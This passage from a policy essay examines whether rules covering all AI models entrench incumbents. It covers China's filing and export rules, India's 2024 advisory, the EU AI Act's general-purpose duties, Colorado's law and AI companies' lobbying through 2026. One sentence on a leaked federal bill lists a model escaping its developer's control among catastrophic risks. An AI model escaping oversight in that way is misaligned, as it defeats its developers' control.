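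China's filing rule has no size threshold and has applied for more than three years, yet Chinese companies now make most of the world's best open-weight models. This is strong evidence against the claim that such a rule must destroy open-model competition. But other causes could have produced that success despite the rule.

Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI laws offer the public little protection and serve largely to signal support for the industry's growth. If so, the formal duties look stricter than they are, and a European or American regulator that enforced the same text literally might get a different result.

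The state also pays some of the companies' costs. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's call for applications, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. A developer that receives more in vouchers than it spends on filing is better off than it would be with neither the vouchers nor the filing requirement.

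Chinese developers have commercial reasons that American ones lack for publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A company without enough chips to serve all its potential customers loses less by letting others host its model. Chinese developers also face distrust in America. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

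Chinese developers also had less foreign competition at home. Covington reported in 2023 that Chinese app stores had removed several generative AI apps, many of which relied on services abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Small developers burdened by a filing rule could still be better off in a market without the strongest foreign companies than in open competition with OpenAI.

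Changes over time within China are a better test, because the filing rule stayed the same while companies changed their minds about openness. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then switched to open releases after seeing the attention DeepSeek's R1 attracted. Alibaba released the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own interface, which Webster attributes mainly to business strategy, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Filing requirements can't explain either change. They seem to influence large Chinese developers' choices less than publicity, chips and cloud revenue do. There is no comparable evidence for small developers, whose decisions rarely make the news.

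### China's move towards a threshold

China's first rule aimed directly at exporting models has thresholds. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required exporters to register from the same day. The controls exclude technology that is already public.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the proposed limits for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the second limit, but its weights are already public. A new model of that size would need a licence, which the government would grant automatically for an open-source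 release. Offering the model through an app or API would not count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports.

The registration form includes fields for the export's recipient, destination and expected value. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download cannot name its recipients, so officials will have to accept less information, which they seem willing to do. Six days after the announcement, the CCTV-affiliated account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

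Automatic approval makes the burden light for now, but the government would have a licensing system it could tighten later. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University for three tiers: simple filing for basic open models, security assessments for frontier ones, and a general ban on openly releasing technology relevant to national security. If China adopted it, the leading open-weight developers would face heavier duties than small ones, the opposite of what proponents of the entrenchment argument predict.

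### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. The ministry told anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission first and to label the model's possible errors. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The previous week, Google's Gemini chatbot had given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered ministers.

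The advisory's wording covered almost every language model, since all of them are unreliable to some degree, and it set no size threshold. The ministry published no application procedure, test or deadline for a decision, so a startup that wanted to comply would not have known what to send or how long to wait. Lawyers also questioned whether an advisory could impose such a duty.

Startup founders objected immediately. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, whose company builds AI tools for Indian farmers, said he had been a fool to think he could bring generative AI to Indian agriculture from San Francisco.

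On 4 March the junior minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the permission requirement was for large platforms and would not apply to startups. This was the exemption argument in its simplest form, but the post did not define a startup, and a founder could not have relied on it in court. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission requirement for everyone, including Google.

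The requirement lasted 14 days, too short a time to affect how many companies entered the market or released models. The protest shows that founders thought a vague permission rule would hurt them. That is useful evidence about investment, because a founder choosing between Bengaluru and San Francisco acts on expectations, but nobody can check whether those expectations were right.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

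The EU's AI Act comes closest to an all-model rule in a market where the leading American and Chinese developers compete. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took more than that. The heavier systemic-risk duties begin at 100 times that amount of compute.

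CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. For most models, though, the duties consist of documents:

| Duty | Closed model | Model released under a qualifying open-source licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Exempt |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt |
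| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt |

The exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. None of the duties in the table requires permission, and open-weight developers can perform all of them before release.

Compliance should cost well below The Future Society's €360,000 estimate, because the final Act does not require developers of ordinary general-purpose models to have a quality management system. If a qualifying open-source developer needs two people for a month to write the copyright policy and the data summary, at $10,000 each, it would spend $20,000. That is about 14 percent of the $140,000 it takes to rent chips for a model at the threshold, and 0.2 percent of the chip rental for a model the size of Llama 3 70B.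 A small developer would notice the expense but would rarely cancel a release over it.

The Commission has also made the summary shorter for small companies. Large developers must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected text from. Small and medium-sized ones can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The fines are a bigger risk to small developers than the duties are. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue but 3 percent of Anthropic's. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a small company the maximum for a late document, though the possibility may still worry cautious investors.

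### Who qualifies for the open-source relief

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models are open-weight but do not qualify.

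Charging money can also end the exemption. Under the guidelines, a developer can sell optional support or run a paid service as long as people can also use the model freely without buying either. Qiu and colleagues read the Act somewhat more strictly, as disqualifying any monetised open-source product.

This condition could be hard for the leading open-weight developers to meet. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have begun to ask companies that host their models for a share of the revenue. A licence that makes hosts pay probably does not count as open-source under the guidelines, so a developer would have to choose between the income and the exemption. For a successful model, the income is likely to be worth far more than the few months of documentation work the exemption saves. The exemption therefore best suits universities and companies that earn their money elsewhere.

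The Act places light duties on companies that modify existing models. A company counts as a developer only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ FLOP. Renting chips for that much training costs about $47,000. A startup could exceed this limit by extensively fine-tuning a model whose training compute is undisclosed, while the same work on a large model with published compute would leave it exempt. This gives startups a small reason to prefer developers that publish their compute.

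A foreign developer can stay out of the European rules by clearly forbidding distribution and use of its model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the legal duties for the model. A European startup could therefore have to summarise training data it has never seen. In practice it would choose another model, so European startups would have fewer models to choose from.

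### Simplification and European releases since August 2025

The European Commission's 2025 simplification proposal left the duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Its main changes concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In May 2026, the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Some relief for small firms now also covers somewhat larger ones. Most of the high-risk rules have never applied, so their effects cannot be studied yet.

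Developers have kept releasing open-weight models in Europe. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the duties for general-purpose models began. In December 2025 France's Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows commercial use and modification.

The Swiss model Apertus shows more about how the rules affect developers with little revenue. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 and documented its training data with the European duties in mind. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as Llama 3 70B, which puts its training compute well above the 10²³ FLOP line. A public research group could evidently meet the requirements, although this one had a national supercomputer and government funding, which most university groups lack.

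Some companies have withheld models from certain places. The licence for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, an open-weight image generator released in September 2025, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The EU's AI Act is one possible reason, but it cannot fully explain the exclusions because the United Kingdom has no such law. Strong data protection laws in all three places may be another reason. Tencent had also withheld a model from the EU in 2024, before the Act's duties applied, though it may have been preparing for them.

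Meta began withholding models from Europe before the AI Act's model duties took effect in August 2025. In 2024 it withheld from European companies its new Llama models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The immediate dispute was over the use of Europeans' personal data for training, which the GDPR governs. Meta also withheld Llama 4 from European companies in April 2025. The AI Act therefore explains only some of the several models missing from Europe.

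The companies known to have withheld models are large. There is no clear evidence of small developers leaving the European market because of the general-purpose duties, but such evidence would be hard to find because small teams don't usually announce a decision not to release a model. Penalties have also been possible for only four months, and developers may have complied loosely, or not at all, during the first year.

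### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated uses of AI and had no threshold based on compute or capability. It applied to systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to document a system's data and limitations. Businesses had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, and tell people when using it to make a decision about them.

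The rules posed little risk to a developer that published general-purpose weights, because its model was not a high-risk system until somebody used it for one of these decisions. The burden fell on the startup that turned the model into a hiring tool and on the employer that bought the tool.

The law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and the impact assessments, but only as users of AI. A five-person startup that developed a hiring tool had the same developer duties as Microsoft. A business also lost the exemption if it trained the system on its own data. A 20-person lender could therefore qualify if it bought a finished product, but not if it fine-tuned an open-weight model on its past loans. This condition made sense as protection against discrimination, since past loans may reflect past bias, but it also favoured finished products over models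 that a small business could adapt itself.

Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000, and each affected consumer could count as a separate violation. A small company that failed to notify 1,000 job applicants might in theory have owed $20 million.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations about its effect on the state's technology industry and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires that people be told about automated decisions, given explanations of unfavourable ones and offered human review.

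Colorado's original duties never applied to anyone, so its experience doesn't show whether they would have driven small companies out. Businesses may have spent money preparing for a law that changed before it took effect. Any such cost probably fell hardest on firms that couldn't afford a lawyer to advise them to wait. The legislature could have avoided it by finalizing the text before setting a start date.

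### Why no case isolates the effect

None of these governments required developers to get permission before publishing the weights of an ordinary model, or to control copies after release. China and Colorado regulated people who offer or use AI, India's advisory applied to platforms, and the EU asks open-source developers mainly for documents. The strictest all-model rules, which would do the most damage to open-weight developers, have not been tested.

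Governments also tended to soften their rules once companies complained. India withdrew its permission requirement within two weeks, Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Researchers can therefore observe only the milder rules that survived, and studying those alone would understate the harm the original versions might have done.

China's filing rule has been in force long enough to study, but there is no otherwise similar country without the rule to compare it with. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones would mix the rule's effects with those of subsidies, chip shortages and the absence of OpenAI. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model there, so American and Chinese developers cannot serve as an unregulated comparison group. A company that changes its documentation for Europe will also usually use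 the same documents everywhere.

The effect should be easier to measure at the EU's 10²³ FLOP line. Researchers could count open-weight releases just below and just above it, before and after August 2025. If the duties deter small developers, releases just above the line should fall relative to those just below it, and developers should start ending training runs early to stay below it. Researchers could also compare how many new licences exclude the EU on each side of the line. Data protection law applies to both groups, so this comparison would help separate the AI Act's effect from the GDPR's. Many small developers do not publish their training compute, but researchers can often estimate it.

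## Who has lobbied for which rules, and what that shows

Since nobody has measured the effects of strict all-model rules, critics often point to who is asking for them. They reason that if the leading AI companies want regulation, those companies must expect to profit from it. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules or regulators to serve themselves rather than the public.

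### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and are its main beneficiaries. Each company has more at stake than any one customer. If a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to two companies, each customer loses $10, too little for most people to write to a politician about, while each company gains $500 million and can hire many lobbyists.

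Stigler thought an industry wants four things from government: subsidies, barriers to new firms, fixed prices, and policies that hold back substitutes for its product or promote complements, the products people use alongside it. Butter makers, for example, want less margarine and more bread. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so they threatened railways less in states where rail journeys were long, and those states tended to allow heavier trucks.

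Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that such rules usually need a second group of supporters. When some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and closed-model developers are the bootleggers.

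*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how large technology firms might promote standards that copy their own internal practices and call them "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply.

The entrenchment theory predicts that AI incumbents will favour broad, costly rules and oppose exemptions for their rivals. Closed developers should especially favour duties that developers cannot perform once they have published a model's weights. A company that merely dislikes costs would oppose any rule that covers it, whoever else is exempt. A company that sincerely fears its own technology would accept some costs but see no need to burden small developers of harmless models.

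### OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government combine licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). Licensing is a barrier to new firms, so the proposal looked like a classic example of regulatory capture.

However, OpenAI's proposed exemptions do not fit the claim that it sought rules to hold back smaller competitors. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), Altman wanted oversight to focus heavily on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, said that businesses and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability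 threshold" without licences or audits.

OpenAI did not say where the licensing threshold should be, though that would have determined which developers needed a licence. A fixed threshold can exempt all of a company's rivals when the company proposes it but cover them a few years later. If Congress had set the threshold just above GPT-4, no open-weight developer would have needed a licence in 2023, but all the leading ones would need one today because their models have since overtaken GPT-4.

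OpenAI's later behaviour fits the capture argument poorly. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators to keep doing what had worked in the past, testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. DeepSeek had released R1 four months earlier, so a company that wanted licences to keep out competitors had more reason to ask for them in 2025 than in 2023.

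### Company positions on state bills

SB 1047 is a better test because companies had to respond to specific wording. The bill's original shutdown requirement threatened open-weight models, so closed developers stood to gain from it and startup investors stood to lose.

| Company | Prediction of the capture argument | Position by the end of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support, because it sold closed models | Opposed, preferring federal rules |
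| Google | Support, because its best models were closed | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Support, because it sold closed models | Asked for amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Meta | Opposition, because it published weights | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition, because it invested in startups | Opposed |

The capture argument's prediction holds for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz but fails for OpenAI and Google. By August the legislature had narrowed the shutdown duty, which removed most of the advantage to closed developers, but neither OpenAI nor Google had backed the earlier version. Dislike of costs explains all four companies' positions better. The capture argument also does not predict the support of Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, for the bill.

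Anthropic's requests are harder to interpret. A letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take. That would have reduced the fixed cost of compliance for every covered developer. But liability after a disaster is a greater burden on developers of open-weight models, who cannot correct a model after releasing it.

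In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law, writing that its requirements would formalise what Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic itself already did. *Law Proofing the Future* warns about this tactic of backing rules that match a company's existing practices. Anthropic also praised the law's exemptions for startups. A law with both features could disadvantage only a competitor that was large enough to be covered and had no safety framework of its own. Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act, complaining that key definitions were too broad or unclear.

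OpenAI and Anthropic split again in 2026 over a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a version requiring independent tests every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Both companies sell closed models and compete for the same customers, so commercial position alone cannot explain why Anthropic endorsed the stricter version.

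### Warnings about open models in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes OpenAI as aiming to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Eight days later, as Khan notes, Anthropic proposed its stricter testing regime, modelled on aviation safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk.

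OpenAI and Anthropic sounded more alike on open weights. Axios reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and observed that closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of their open rivals. Anthropic stressed that nobody can withdraw published weights, while OpenAI emphasized distillation. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

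The commercial motive for complaining about distillation is more obvious than the one for complaining about safety. A company that spends billions on a model loses money if a competitor can cheaply copy much of the model's ability, whether or not the copy is dangerous. Advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft would also lead to restrictions on models whose developers had not copied anyone.

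Kimi K3's launch on 16 July made the question urgent. The US government accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed Fable 5 model to build K3, and Moonshot denied it. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose conduct amounted to theft.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

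Twenty-five companies and groups published an open letter on 24 July urging the US government not to crack down on open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

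Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues against banning open models because they strengthen competition and let many more people look for flaws. It asks policymakers to expand access to computing, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and address unlawful copying through targeted laws that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

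Constantin pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leaders in closed models, were missing from the letter's first list of signatories and would gain most from a crackdown. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI later wrote that a federal framework should avoid "entrenching incumbents".

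The late signatures from OpenAI and Google are only weak evidence against the prediction, because both companies publish some open-weight models. Signing also committed them to little, since the letter does not mention a specific bill and they could still support strict testing.

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July it published the statement in which Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and favoured chip controls on China. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and for mandatory pre-release safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

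The last proposal is a frontier-only rule with a capability threshold, since Anthropic welcomed recent industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. ChinaTechNews left out this limit when it summarized the proposal as testing for all models. Amodei also wanted tests to determine whether open models pose extra risk, rather than have lawmakers decide beforehand.

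Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because the ban would have removed some of its strongest competitors from the American market. The other measures are more favourable to the company. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would fall almost entirely on others and would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but it already has the staff to carry them out.

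The exemption is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than it seems, because the startups and universities it would spare take few sales from the company. A "sufficiently capable" threshold would cover Moonshot, which does compete with Anthropic. The models that can help most with a cyberattack also tend to be the best at programming, so a threshold based on danger would cover many of the models that threaten an incumbent's revenue. Someone could therefore choose the same threshold to prevent catastrophes or to protect market share.

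On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The effect on competition would depend on whom an agreement covered. Slowing only the leading companies would let the open-weight developers a few months behind them catch up, while slowing everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage.

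### Who gains from open weights and light rules

The letter's signatories also had commercial interests. In Stigler's terms, an open-weight model is a substitute for Anthropic's product and a complement to Nvidia's. Shepard (2026) points out that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so raise chip sales at firms like Nvidia.

For example, suppose a task costs a customer $10 on a closed model, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 goes to the model's developer. If competition from open-weight models cuts the developer's $6 to $1, the price falls to $5. If the customer then runs twice as many tasks, spending on computing rises from $4 to $8, while the developer's income falls from $6 to $2.

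The signatories that gain in this way include chip makers such as AMD and Intel, and companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and CoreWeave that run models for others or rent out computers. Microsoft and Amazon sell computing to customers of both open and closed models. Spotify, Uber and DoorDash are potential buyers and would benefit from lower prices. The letter's request for wider access to computing would also help the companies that sell it, especially if the government paid for it, a subsidy of the kind Stigler described.

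Nvidia had a further reason to oppose Anthropic, because the chip controls that Amodei wants would cost it sales in China.

Investors benefit from light rules through their stakes in startups. Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter and has also spent money on elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have backed political fundraising that pledged tens of millions of dollars for "industry-friendly policies". Brockman's involvement makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders are counting on strict regulation to make the company dominant.

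This coalition also has supporters with public-interest motives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". That concern is real whether or not Nvidia shares it, and it gives politicians a better public reason to oppose restrictions than Nvidia's chip sales would.

Many of the companies resisting restrictions are incumbents themselves. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all signed, and by revenue and market position they are at least as much incumbents as Anthropic is. Incumbents therefore disagreed about regulation in the July dispute. One leading seller of closed models wanted mandatory tests for itself and its strongest competitors, while most larger technology companies wanted the government to leave open weights alone.

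### Sacks and Amodei in August

In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had signed the July letter, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast and is a venture capital investor as well as a political adviser, repeated the charge that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow.

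Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, Kahn reports. As evidence, Amodei cited exemptions in rules the company had favoured, some based on revenue or training expenditure and others on capability. He thought that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power, and that both views are too simple because the effect depends on what a rule requires.

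Sacks responded by warning of a "DMV for AI" and said a new agency would handicap the United States against China. He wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei's evidence rebuts part of the charge, because the American thresholds show that exemptions for small companies protect startups. But Sacks was also worried about open-weight models at the frontier, and Amodei said only that the rules should "leave room" for those models while addressing their particular risks. How much room they would have depends on whether the rules impose duties that continue after a model is released.

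Kahn sides mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not how many restaurants the city would have without the rules. Each restaurant also serves only one neighbourhood, while an AI developer can come much closer to supplying every customer from one place.

### The leaked bill in October

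On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. If Anthropic wanted strict rules that would severely harm its rivals, it could have proposed them in this draft.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's strict conditions for stopping a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

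Safety advocates were furious, mainly because they found the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to its developer, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also have overridden several state laws and barred states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

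Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the company's June framework into legal language at policymakers' request and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said that the risk thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that with a risk this severe, the government should be able to halt the model first and argue in court afterwards.

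The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that uncertified auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety but would also hold down the fixed cost of compliance. A company trying to price out competitors would prefer expensive audits from a few licensed firms.

Weak rules can also be a form of capture, because they spare the industry at the public's expense, and Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won. But Anthropic seems to have wanted protection from the government more than from rivals. In June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, so Anthropic knew that an official order to withhold a model could hurt its sales. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect any frontier developer from such an order, including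 Anthropic's competitors.

The episode also differs from Yandle's account. Bootleggers, who profit from a rule, do well when Baptists, who support it on moral grounds, campaign for the principle and ignore the drafting. In this case the moral advocates read the draft within days and turned against the company that was supposed to be their partner.

### Capture in news coverage

People can easily pick single episodes to suit an argument. Birhane and colleagues took a more systematic approach in a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, and officials moving to jobs in the companies they had regulated, then looked for them in 100 news articles.

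The first 25 articles came from a collection the researchers had gathered while discussing the subject, so they were likely to contain examples of capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people independently labelled each article. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

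They found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles had none. The results depended heavily on how they chose the articles:

| Finding | 25 selected articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture | 79 | 170 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles using the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |

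The arguments that Birhane and colleagues recorded point strongly towards looser rules, though they did not count how often capture ran in each direction. Of the 49 articles that contained a justification for capture, 16 included the claim that regulation stifles innovation and 15 included complaints about red tape. Other common themes were competitiveness and the national interest. None of the eleven types of justification they identified is a call for tougher rules on the speaker's own industry.

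This is useful evidence that AI companies usually lobby for less regulation, but the method could easily have missed lobbying for more. The list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them to win stricter rules. It also includes breaking or misreading laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy, though many economists would not call that capture. The sample ends more than a year before the dispute over Kimi K3. The labellers also initially disagreed so much that the exact counts deserve less confidence than the general pattern.

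One mechanism on the list, large companies recruiting small ones to oppose a policy, applies directly to arguments about entrenchment. Startups have good reasons to object to rules that cover all models, but a large company like Nvidia also has a reason to recruit them, because they make more sympathetic witnesses.

Politicians can use the charge of regulatory capture in the same way. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a draft order, leaked in late 2025, that blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The draft sought to override those laws, which many large technology companies also wanted. It therefore used an accusation against some companies to justify a policy that other companies favored.

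### Motive and effect

A company's public support for startup exemptions is weak evidence of its motives, because opposing them looks bad. Suppose a company that wants protection from rivals would publicly support exemptions 70 percent of the time, and a sincere company 90 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, on hearing a company's support, lower the chance that it wants protection only from 50 to 44 percent.

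Support for a rule that costs a company money and gives it no advantage is better evidence of sincerity. If both motives start out equally likely, and a company protecting its market position would back such a rule 10 percent of the time and a sincere one 60 percent, then support for the rule lowers the chance of a protective motive to 14 percent. Few real proposals separate the two motives that clearly. Anthropic's support for independent tests every six months in Massachusetts comes closer than its praise for exemptions, although its existing testing team gives it an advantage there too.

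Even knowing for certain why a company backed a rule would not settle whether the rule is good. A test that stopped a model from helping someone build a pandemic virus would be worth having even if Anthropic backed it only to slow Moonshot. Likewise, open weights can lower prices for startups and help researchers even if Nvidia supports them only to sell chips.

Rules written in good faith can also entrench incumbents. Safety groups sponsored SB 1047, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Yet because of a loosely worded definition, the bill's original shutdown duty could have protected closed models from some future competition.

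Lobbying does provide some evidence of a rule's effects, because companies know their own costs better than legislators do. When OpenAI and Google oppose a bill, they probably do not expect it to make them richer. When a company asks for a particular clause, legislators can check what that clause would do to its rivals. A mandatory pre-release test would do limited damage to competition, whoever proposed it, if developers of open-weight models could pass it and the government had a deadline to respond. A request to add continuous monitoring to the same bill would deserve much more suspicion if it came from a company that already monitors its users.
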